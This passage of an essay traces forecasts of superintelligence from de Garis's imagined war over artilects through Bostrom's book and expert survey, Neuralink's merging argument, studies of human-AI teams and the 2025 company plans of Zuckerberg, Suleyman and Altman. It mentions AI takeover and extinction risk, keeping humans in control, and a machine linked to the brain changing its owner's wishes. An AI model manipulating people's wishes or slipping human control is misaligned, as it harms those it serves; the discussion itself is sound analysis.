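De Garis also simplified the dispute on purpose. He admitted that he described the two camps in black-and-white terms for dramatic effect, chose their names to favour the Cosmists, and did not make the cyborgs a full third party, partly to keep the story simple. He had learned to handle the press in the 1980s, when he campaigned for men's liberation and appeared in the media more than 150 times. In Entman's terms, he had chosen a frame. Reducing the dispute to two sides and a yes-or-no question makes a violent ending seem natural and draws attention away from the option of limiting particular machines.

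De Garis considered eight ways in which people might avoid disaster and judged each improbable. Disaster could still be improbable, because if each way had one chance in ten, and no two could happen together, the chance that one of them would happen would be 80 per cent. He even called one of them, in which the artilects ignore people and leave the planet, "definitely plausible". When de Garis first described his ideas to *Wired*, Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noticed that this outcome resembles Moravec's forecast that machines in space might leave the Earth alone for a while.

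De Garis's forecast also depends on machines improving slowly. He wrote that if only a few years separated the first signs of real intelligence from explosive growth, there would be no time for a debate or for a war between people. He expected the gap to last decades, because he thought neuroscientists would have to work out the brain one piece at a time. He doubted that anyone would build a machine with human intelligence before about 2050.

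### *Building Gods*

De Garis guessed that few people would read his book and thought a film would do more. He had helped found a small company, Artilect Productions, and wanted to make a Hollywood thriller that audiences could not dismiss as fiction when they left the cinema. Documentary makers soon took up his ideas.

In the film *Building Gods*, Gumbs (2006) interviewed a brain builder, a cyborg, a philosopher and a theologian about machines more intelligent than people. This account relies on an unsigned description on the website CosmoLearning, whose writer names only de Garis, the brain builder. The cyborg is Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who had electronics implanted in his own arm. The philosopher is reportedly Nick Bostrom, and the theologian is reportedly Anne Foerst.

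If the reported cast is right, the speakers wanted different things. De Garis wanted artilects but also feared them. Warwick hoped to improve himself by connecting his nervous system to a computer. Bostrom supported human enhancement, but by 2002 he had also warned that a badly designed superintelligence could destroy humanity. Foerst had worked with robot builders at MIT and argued in a 2004 book that people should be ready to accept some robots as members of their community. They took these positions elsewhere, and Gumbs may have used only part of them.

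According to the description, most directors would have spent half the film on when such machines might arrive, but Gumbs goes straight to larger questions. These include what life, intelligence and a soul are, how society would treat the difference between people who become cyborgs and people who do not, and what use superintelligent machines would have for human beings. Leaving out dates saved the film from forecasts that would soon look foolish, but it also gave viewers less chance to ask whether the machines were possible at all. The listed questions do not include who should decide whether to build them, and nothing in the description suggests that anyone argued for Engelbart's alternative, in which computers help people think without replacing or altering them.

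De Garis admits in the film that people and machines might evolve together and so avoid a split. The viewer who wrote the description thought he seemed embarrassed to say so, because a middle way would spoil his story. That viewer was evidently sympathetic to *transhumanism*, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. The viewer found the film grey and ambiguous but not hostile to the movement, noted a caption saying that transhumanists want technology to advance ethically, and warned that newcomers might find the film frightening.

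The film's effect on viewers' beliefs is unknown, because nobody seems to have asked them what they believed before and after watching it. CosmoLearning counted 10,045 views of its page for the film over about fifteen years, but the total audience was larger because the film also circulated on Google Video.

### Other films of the period

Several other directors made films about the same forecasts and often interviewed the same people. A BBC programme, Wellcome Collection's *Human version 2.0* (2006), showed how modest the laboratory evidence still was. One scientist had made a rat that he could steer by computer. Another was using electrodes to read signals from a monkey's brain and use them to move a machine. The programme also showed Kurzweil, who was optimistic, arguing with de Garis over whether the rise of artilects would be good for humanity.

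The table compares four feature-length films or series. It is based on descriptions, cast lists, an announcement and a review, so the last column is a rough guide.

| Film | Main speakers | Future shown | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Technocalyps* (2006) | Kurzweil, Moravec, Minsky, de Garis, the Dalai Lama and critics of technology | People overcome their limits and create higher forms of intelligent life | An enquiry that includes believers and doubters |
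| *Transcendent Man* (2009) | Kurzweil, with de Garis and Warwick among others | People merge with machines and escape death | Mostly admiring |
| *Plug & Pray* (2010) | Weizenbaum, Kurzweil and the robot builder Hiroshi Ishiguro | Humanlike robots, and people who merge with machines | Sceptical, with Weizenbaum as the chief critic |
| *The Singularity* (2012) | Announced in 2009: Bostrom, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others | People transcend biology and create greater intelligence, perhaps within two decades | Interested in both the promise and the danger |

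Films For Action's *Technocalyps* (2006) describes the Belgian artist Frank Theys's three-part series as an enquiry into the scientific, ethical and metaphysical sides of transhumanism. Theys had the widest range of speakers, including the historian David Noble, who had traced Western enthusiasm for technology to Christian hopes of salvation, and Rael, the leader of a religion based on belief in visitors from space.

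*Transcendent Man* follows Kurzweil, who hoped to live long enough to live for ever. The reviewer for Scientific American complained that his claims went unchallenged in the film. When pressed to name a mistake, Kurzweil mentioned his prediction that self-driving cars would be common by then, but quickly added that Google's had already driven more than 225,000 kilometres. The reviewer concluded that Kurzweil counts his errors as predictions that have yet to come true. By that standard, he could be wrong only about predictions with firm dates, although self-driving cars did come later. *Plug & Pray* set Kurzweil against Weizenbaum, a determined opponent who had argued since the 1970s that people should not give computers certain tasks.

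*The Singularity Film* (2009), an announcement by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gave December 2009 as the planned release date for *The Singularity*, a film in which several of the institute's members were to appear. It came out in 2012. The director, Doug Wolens, recalled in Gizmodo that he had no proper funding and began filming interviews with affordable consumer cameras. The subject became respectable while he worked. Stanford University hosted the first Singularity Summit in 2006, and a few years later Singularity University opened at a NASA site with support from Google and Microsoft.

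De Garis appears in *Technocalyps*, *Building Gods*, the BBC programme and *Transcendent Man*, and alongside Goertzel in *Singularity or Bust*. Because the directors often filmed the same few experts, someone who watched all of these documentaries might have overestimated how many experts expected artilects. People with dramatic forecasts also make better interviewees for a documentary than researchers who think the question is premature. The films show which futures were presented to audiences, but they are poor evidence of what most AI researchers believed.

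### Apocalypse and forecast

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, argued that the forecasts in popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil, de Garis and others resembled ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world divided between good and evil. They expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in new, glorified bodies. In Geraci's reading, the AI writers feel trapped in weak, mortal bodies. They expect a world of pure mind and hope to enter it by moving their own minds into machines. They believe that evolution, rather than God, guarantees this will happen.

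Geraci also argued that the promises had practical uses, because a field that offers salvation attracts attention and money. Brown and Michael say something similar about expectations in general, but Geraci adds a reason why the promise of salvation might appeal to people who would ignore an ordinary sales pitch.

The comparison suits Kurzweil well, since he offered his readers eternal life and hoped to bring back his dead father. It suits de Garis less well because nobody in his story can count on being saved. The machines the Cosmists worship may kill them, and de Garis did not expect to live to see an artilect. Still, he wrote openly about gods, awe and worship, and the war he imagined somewhat resembles a last battle between two irreconcilable sides. Several of the features Geraci picked out also occur in political movements. Revolutionaries, for example, have often felt like strangers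 in a corrupt society and expected history to lead to a perfect one.

Defenders of the forecasts reply that a prediction's resemblance to religious prophecy is no evidence that it is false. In the 1950s, a warning that fire from the sky could destroy the world's cities in a day sounded like the Book of Revelation, but it accurately described nuclear weapons. People may also believe something because it comforts or thrills them and still be right. To refute Kurzweil or de Garis, a critic has to find a fault in their arguments, for example in the step from processing speed to intelligence.

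Geraci's comparison is more useful for deciding where to look for such faults. A forecaster who badly wants an outcome, or finds it magnificent, may not notice that his argument is missing a step. De Garis had calculations for the speed of an artilect and a graph of the deaths in the war, but he based his claim that an artilect would be worth those deaths mainly on the awe he felt when he looked at the stars.

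## Superintelligence and the case for merging, 2014 to 2024

Fisher and Severini report that in 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that most of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of Ray Kurzweil's kind of optimism. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom persuaded many influential people to take a similar forecast seriously.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware, much as Moravec had done, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. That paper appeared in a journal of futures studies, but his 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a New York Times best-seller. The book argues, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Bill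 Gates, Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the book.

### Five routes to superintelligence

Bostrom did not claim, as Kurzweil had, that a law of history made superintelligence certain. He compared five ways in which it might come about:

- **Artificial intelligence:** programmers write software that reaches human level and then helps to improve itself.
- **Whole brain emulation:** engineers scan a brain in detail and run a working copy of it on a computer.
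- **Biological cognition:** people raise human intelligence itself, for example by genetic selection.
- **Brain-computer interfaces:** surgeons connect people's brains directly to computers.
- **Networks and organisations:** people and machines work together so well that the group becomes superintelligent.

He thought that having several routes made eventual success more likely, because one could fail without blocking the others. He also thought the biological route had surprising potential. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that laboratories might carry out many rounds of embryo selection within one human generation, and that the resulting population might be cleverer on average than anyone who has ever lived. One member of the group rewrote I. J. Good's argument about the intelligence explosion, replacing the machine with an "ultraintelligent person". Another member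 answered that such a person would still fall short of Good's definition, because even a genius has too little time and memory to become an expert in every field.

Bostrom expected biological enhancement to produce a weak form of superintelligence at most. Only artificial intelligence and brain emulation seemed to him capable of producing stronger forms. In his view, the larger effect of enhancement might be to produce cleverer scientists, who would then build superhuman machines sooner. This is a problem for people who favour human enhancement as an alternative to those machines.

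The route to superintelligence also matters for safety. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for the public in The Conversation, Bostrom disliked methods that copy parts of the brain or rely on huge amounts of computing, because engineers could succeed with them before they understood what they were building.

### Why Bostrom doubted implants

Brain implants fared worst in the comparison. Comments on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quote Bostrom's reasons at length. He began with the medical risks, including infection, bleeding and electrodes that move. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. A severely disabled patient might accept such risks, but a healthy volunteer would want a very large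 benefit.

Bostrom then argued that healthy people already get most of that benefit by using a computer outside the body through their eyes and hands, at far less expense and without surgery. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the brain is specialised for interpreting them. Sending in more data would not make anyone think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts that interpret it, which make up nearly all of the brain. By then they would have built an artificial brain, which could run outside the body, so no surgery would be needed. He also doubted that people could download ideas from one another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

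Several LessWrong readers disagreed. One pointed out that Bostrom had discussed information going into the brain, whereas people's output is only a few bits a second, so there might be easy gains in output. Others expected surgery to become safer. They thought doctors would develop the methods for patients first, and that healthy people would then gradually start using the treatments as enhancements, as some already do with drugs for attention disorders. Both points are reasonable, but the second only shows how healthy people might come to have implants, not that these would make them much more intelligent.

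### The survey of experts

Bostrom based his dates on surveys of experts, including one he carried out in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided words such as "singularity" that might put people off. They invited about 550 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field.

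| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of such a machine | Median probability of superintelligence within 30 years after it | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
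| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The 31 per cent in the last column is the average share of points that the experts gave to "bad" and "extremely bad" outcomes, not the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. Each respondent divided 100 points among five outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe, so even someone fairly optimistic could have contributed to the 31. The two good outcomes received 52 points on average.

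The overall median of 2040 also depends heavily on the AGI participants, who gave the earliest date and supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The other three groups all gave dates between 2048 and 2050. For a 90 per cent chance, the overall median was 2075, and about one respondent in six said that this level of confidence would never be justified.

Fisher and Severini argue that surveys like this one made the old singularity forecasts seem scientifically credible. They point out that Bostrom rejected the reasoning of Vinge and Kurzweil but then relied on the opinions of a community those writers had influenced. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. People who think the subject is confused are less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part because he considered "any discussion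 of imminent super-intelligence" misguided and the questionnaire biased.

To check whether the people who had not replied expected later dates, Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 of them and got three more answers. Those answers gave no sign of later dates, but three is too few to settle the matter. Among the 100 most cited authors, about half of the 29 who replied gave a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Depending on what the other 71 thought, anywhere from about 15 to about 86 of the 100 could have held that view.

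An earlier poll suggests that the choice of respondents matters. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 per cent of those voting said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a higher standard than doing most jobs, which may explain part of the difference between the polls.

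Some points count in the survey's favour. The most cited authors did not come from Bostrom's conferences, yet the date they gave was close to the philosophers' and only ten years later than the AGI enthusiasts'. Fisher and Severini think it likely that singularity writers had shaped the answers, but did not ask any respondents for their reasons. Computer scientists also worried about machines taking over long before Vinge or Kurzweil wrote about it. When Donald Michie polled 67 of them in the early 1970s, about half of those who answered a question on this risk called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

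How much the criticism matters depends on what the survey is used to support. It is poor evidence that human-level machines will arrive around 2040. Müller and Bostrom said that they wanted to find out what experts thought, not to make a sound prediction, and that forecasts tend to fall about 25 years ahead whenever they are made. To argue that the risks deserve research, Bostrom needed only to show that a fair number of competent people took them seriously. The 21 per cent from the most cited authors is enough for that, even if those who did not reply were less worried.

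### Musk's argument for merging

Musk agreed with Bostrom about the danger but drew the opposite conclusion about implants. In 2016 he founded Neuralink, which develops brain-computer interfaces. His case for merging depends on how fast people and machines can communicate.

Musk repeated this argument on Chinese television in September 2026, in an interview reported by 每经网 in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). He said people can transmit about 100 bits a second at best, while computers exchange trillions, so even an AI that wanted to serve people would find talking to them like talking to a tree. Raising the human rate would therefore improve *alignment*, the fit between what people want and what machines do. 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) describes Neuralink's final aim as a symbiosis in which people process information fast enough to compete with AI, which would remove the danger to society.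 Musk admitted that present devices are far from this.

By his figures, a message that one computer sends another in a second would take a person more than 300 years to send. An implant that made people a thousand times faster would cut this to about four months. That would be a huge improvement for a person, but the computer would still spend nearly all its time waiting.

It is also doubtful whether people have anything to send at such speeds. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human thought and action run at about 10 bits a second. A very good typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit of new information because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in many other activities, and they expected a person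 with an implant to communicate at about the same speed. If they are right, the brain itself limits the speed, and a faster connection would not increase it.

A further question is what the human part of a merged mind would contribute. If a person's own thinking takes up six minutes of an hour-long task, the task would still take six minutes with an infinitely fast machine and connection. A rival machine working alone would finish almost at once. The merged mind could keep up only by leaving the person out of most decisions, and the machine would then be doing nearly all the work. A member of the reading group on Bostrom's book made the same objection to superintelligent teams of people and AI, and was told that without human initiative the machine's abilities "would not come into action".

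That answer is better than it may seem, because a small contribution can still be decisive. Ashby used a single bit to choose a plumber, and his secretary did the rest. Similarly, people might supply the goals of a merged mind and leave the thinking to the machine. But choosing goals takes few bits, so it does not obviously require surgery. Musk could reply that people need to explain their wishes in detail and correct misunderstandings quickly, as Wiener's story of the monkey's paw suggests. A faster connection would help people who know exactly what they want but cannot say it fast enough. More often, people have not worked out what they want, and a faster connection would not speed that up.

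A fast connection also would not determine who is in control. If a machine could send signals into the brain as easily as it received them, it might change its owner's wishes instead of carrying them out. Merging might make people obsolete in practice, leaving them only a nominal role.

### What implants had achieved by late 2026

Even if the brain is the slow part for healthy people, someone who is paralysed has far more to say than their muscles can convey, so an implant can help them a great deal.

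In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed below the neck in an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Before that, he had controlled a computer with a stick in his mouth. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement, and he could then move a cursor, play chess and send messages by thought. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE, Vance called him the closest thing to a cyborg and wrote that he would have AI "fused right into his brain". The implant only reads his intention to move and passes it to a computer.

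The hardware had early faults. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that figure for the second patient, at a time when only 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working. Later patients did better, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). Several matched the 8 to 10 bits a second of an able-bodied person using a mouse, one passed 10 in his first week, and some typed up to 40 words a minute. These speeds are impressive for people who cannot move their hands, though they would be ordinary for an able-bodied person. The company reported no serious harm from the device.

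Speech has begun to return too. In October 2026 a man who had lost his voice made phone calls to his wife in a voice generated from his brain activity, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. He could also think the words "Hey Neuralink" and give a task to Grok, an AI system, which carried it out on his computer. This is the nearest any of these patients has come to merging with AI, but a healthy person can give Grok the same tasks by speaking aloud.

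Other companies have similar aims. Space Daily's *China approved the world's first commercial brain implant before Neuralink* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators approved an implant called NEO in March 2026 for people paralysed by spinal injuries. Its sensors rest on the membrane around the brain instead of piercing the brain, and users control a robotic glove with it. The American company Paradromics implanted its speech device in a first patient in June, and doctors will follow her for six years. Haber's *Çığır açan beyin implantı ilk hastaya takıldı!* (2026) notes that the company had not yet published any peer-reviewed results. Landymore's *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (2026) describes a device that can now be sold in Europe.

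All of these devices restore an ability that illness or injury took away, though Erler and Müller would class some of them as hybrids. None of these reports describes a healthy person who thinks or decides better because of an implant. Bostrom's expectation that treatment would be much easier than enhancement has held up so far.

Progress has also been slower than Musk promised. On the last day of 2025 he wrote that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the company had treated a little over 30 people by late November 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed a larger trial for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink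 Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, cautions that this allows Neuralink to test the implant, not sell it.

### Chess teams

Defenders of merging often point to chess. One LessWrong reader argued in reply to Bostrom that a brain-machine hybrid should combine the strengths of both, just as a competent player with a laptop could beat the best human players as well as much more powerful computers.

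For some years this was true. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in Spain in a match where both players could consult a chess program. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. They were good at getting their programs to examine the right positions and at comparing the results. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working together could matter more than a stronger player or a faster computer.

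The advantage depended on the programs having weaknesses that people could recognise. Early programs calculated accurately but misjudged some long-term plans, so people sometimes had good reason to overrule them. Those occasions became rarer as programmers removed the weaknesses. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had used the chess teams as a model for the future of work, was asking whether the teams would soon lose their advantage. In 2017 the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, then beat one of the strongest existing programs in a 100-game match without losing a game. Today a grandmaster who overrules a leading program will usually choose a worse move.

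No single match marks when people stopped helping chess computers play better. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, people still choose the moves, but at the top level nearly every game is a draw. Good predicted in 1965 that the imaginative part of chess would gradually become routine, which is roughly what happened. Another LessWrong reader guessed that an implant might help human-computer teams in very fast games, where entering a move takes time, but would make little difference in ordinary ones.

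### People and AI on the same task

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so other work might turn out differently. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments in their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

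They expressed each result as a difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of the scores, a measure called Hedges' *g*. Their two main comparisons gave opposite answers:

- People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).
- People with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

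If scores follow a bell curve, the first figure means that the average person with AI does better than about three quarters of people without it. The second means that the average combination of person and AI does worse than 59 per cent of the performances by the better of the two working alone.

People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on telling birds apart in pictures, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

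The difficulty in the hotel review task is knowing when to overrule the AI. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 88 per cent of the time, so an ideal judge could do much better than 73 per cent. But when the two disagreed, the AI would be right more than two-thirds of the time. A person who could not tell which disagreements the AI had got wrong would do best to accept its answer every time, but most people do not do this.

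The type of task also mattered. Combinations produced losses on decisions, where people chose among given options, and gains on creative work such as writing. But the average creative gain was small enough to be due to chance, and creative tasks supplied only about a tenth of the results. Very few experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the job, as Licklider had proposed. Most showed people the AI's suggestion and let them decide. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against that arrangement and weaker evidence against partnership in general. Most of the systems were also older and less capable than those that followed, and the results suggest that people would find it harder to add anything to a more capable system.

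Experiments published since then have found both gains and losses. In a study released in 2025 and published the next year in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. AI systems working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people who consulted the same systems did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their usual sources. Those using AI often left out important details or failed to recognise the right suggestion. The loss occurred in the conversation, not in the systems' medical knowledge. The systems dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

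In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers. Those with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. When the assistant temporarily broke down, workers who had used it still did better than before they had it, so they had apparently learned something from it. A Polish study from the same year suggests that AI can also weaken skills. Doctors who had become used to AI in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of examinations without it, compared with 28 per cent before its introduction. The study was observational, and the patients or workload may also have changed. The contrast is still plausible, because the support workers read advice on handling customers that they could learn from, while the doctors had a machine that marked suspicious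 spots for them.

For intelligence amplification in Engelbart's sense, the relevant comparison is between people working with AI and people working alone, and the evidence there is mostly encouraging. An employer deciding whether to keep a person in the job at all has reason to compare the combination with whichever of the two, person or AI, does better alone.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson had already argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that the way engineers design AI affects that decision. Alan Turing had proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, and many researchers made imitating people their goal. Brynjolfsson thought this was a mistake, because machines that imitate workers can replace them, and workers who can be replaced lose the power to bargain for higher wages. Wealth and political influence then pass to the machines' owners. He called this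 a trap because the workers would have too little power left to change it. When machines complement workers instead, the workers keep their bargaining power because the owners still need people to work with the machines.

Brynjolfsson also argued that imitating humans was too modest a goal. He asked readers to imagine that the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines to do all the work of the ancient Greeks. The Greeks would no longer have needed to work, but they would still have lived with clay pots and ancient medicine. Most of the rise in living standards since then came from things that no ancient Greek could do. He thought there were too many incentives to replace workers, including a US tax system that taxes wages more heavily than capital, and he wanted governments to tax the two more equally.

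Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb objected in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that nobody can tell in advance which inventions will replace human skills and which will amplify them. Navigation software imitates the knowledge that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring. It made that knowledge less valuable, but it also let millions of people who lacked it earn money by driving. An engineer who refused to imitate human skills would have protected the taxi drivers and held back the new ones.

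This is a good objection to choosing between research projects by whether they imitate people. It is a weaker objection to Brynjolfsson's worry about power, because drivers who need no special knowledge are also easy to replace, and self-driving cars can replace them all. His remedy, fairer taxes, would remove one reason for employers to prefer machines, but it would not give people anything to add when a machine does the work better without them, as happened with the chess teams.

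## Promises and warnings after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a web browser could try a machine that wrote fluent text on almost any subject. Rehak (2025) writes in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that AI became an urgent public issue virtually overnight. Philosophers, futurists and documentary makers had been arguing about superintelligence for decades. Investors and company heads joined them, and eventually so did the US government.

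### God-like AI and the extinction statement

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published an essay in the Financial Times called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He thought the abbreviation AGI was too bland for a machine that could develop by itself and transform the world around it. He wrote that such a machine might bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race" (quoted in Longreads, 2023). A researcher he knew had told him that AGI could arrive at any time "from now onwards" (Al-Sibai, *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*).

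Hogarth used religious language as a warning, whereas de Garis had used it partly out of awe. Hogarth admitted that he had helped fund the race. He asked companies to cooperate, spend more on alignment research and accept government oversight. He also suggested that governments allow work on God-like AI only in one highly secure facility, which he called the island, while companies continued to sell narrower systems. Two months later, the British government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute.

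In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement could attract so many signatures because it gave no probability, blamed nobody and proposed no remedy. People who wanted to ban superintelligence could sign it alongside people who were trying to build it first. The signatures show that many leading researchers took the danger seriously, but not that they agreed on what to do.

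### Three company plans

By 2025, company heads were describing superintelligence in the language of intelligence amplification. In June, Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on how he expected the transition to superintelligence to feel. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta followed in July with a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. In November, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, set out his plan in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*.

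| Plan | Who sets the goals | What happens to work | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" | Each user | People spend less time on office software and more on creating and connecting | AI replaces large parts of society |
| Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" | People, who keep each system within a limited field and restrict what it does alone | AI supports human roles and adds to them | People lose control, or the technology does not improve their lives |
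| Altman's "gentle singularity" | Society sets broad limits and users choose within them | Whole classes of jobs disappear, and people find new things to do | AI works against people's long-term wishes, or a few people, companies or countries control it |

Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a superintelligence of their own that would help them reach their goals, be better friends and become who they wanted to be. He contrasted this with the plan of unnamed others in the industry, who would use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output".

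His letter does not explain how this would protect anyone's income. An accountant might own a personal superintelligence and still lose her job, because her employer could use another copy of the same system to do the accounts. She could then pursue her own aspirations only if she had money from somewhere else, which could well be the dole Zuckerberg rejects.

It is also unclear how far users would control the goals. Zuckerberg expected people to wear glasses that pick up what they see and hear, so that the system would learn about them in depth. Such a system could help users a great deal, but it would also be very good at influencing what they want. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it has a reason to use that influence. Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which satisfies people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones.

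Rehak also argues that promises to "democratise" AI usually mean that many people may use a system, not that they have any say in how it works. Only a few organisations can afford to build the largest systems, and they lease access while keeping control. Meta had been an exception because it published models that others could run and alter, but Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that the company would have to be careful about what it released this way. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might retreat from the practice. Doing so would have a good safety rationale, since people can strip the safeguards from a published model, but it would also leave users with less control.

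### Suleyman's limits

Suleyman wrote more openly about the danger. He asked how anyone could control a machine designed to keep getting smarter, and said that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer. He argued that every laboratory would have to keep its systems under control for ever. He therefore proposed avoiding the most general kind of superintelligence and building systems for particular problems, with limits on how much they could do on their own. In a later message to his team's recruits, he described the aim as AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it".

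Suleyman accepted that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep humans in control, and he called acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission", according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025).

Suleyman's best example was medical diagnosis. Microsoft had tested a system on difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and it got 85 per cent right, while doctors got about 20 per cent. The doctors had worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI, so the comparison understates what they can do in a hospital. Still, the example does not fit easily with the promise to support human roles. A hospital that believed these figures would have little reason to let a doctor overrule the machine's diagnosis. In the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled, when the AI was better than people at a task, adding a person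 usually made the results worse. Suleyman could reply that better diagnoses would help doctors examine, comfort and treat patients, but medicine would be a different job if machines made the diagnoses.

Another of his examples, an AI companion he wanted everyone to have, doesn't fit the limits at all. It would help people learn, work and feel supported, and would push back when that was in their best interests. It would need to know about nearly everything, and somebody would have to decide what a person's best interests are.

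Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI and limited the size of the models it could train. So when Suleyman announced a more restrained kind of superintelligence, Microsoft was entering a field it had previously had to stay out of. The restraint may be sincere, but competition could weaken it. Suleyman acknowledged that less safe designs might develop faster, and he called for companies and governments to coordinate.

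### Altman's smooth curve

Altman claimed that "the takeoff has started". AI was already helping people do AI research, which he called a "larval version" of machines that improve themselves. But he expected life in the 2030s to be familiar in the ways that matter most, with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes. He wrote that progress looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back, but that it is "one smooth curve".

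Even smooth progress in AI can be hard to adapt to. If AI's output doubled every year, each year would add as much as all the previous years combined, while retraining a worker would take about as long as before. Altman also wrote that research might one day advance by a decade in a month, which would leave little time to adjust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for his candour but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when Mowshowitz thinks that by default it will not be.

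Altman was blunter about work than the other two. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear but thought a much richer world could afford new policies. He wrote that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs fake, and he hoped future jobs would look just as fake to people today. He also thought people would keep an advantage over AI because they care about other people and not very much about machines. Chess partly supports him, since audiences still follow human grandmasters whom any good program could beat, but few players make a living from those audiences.

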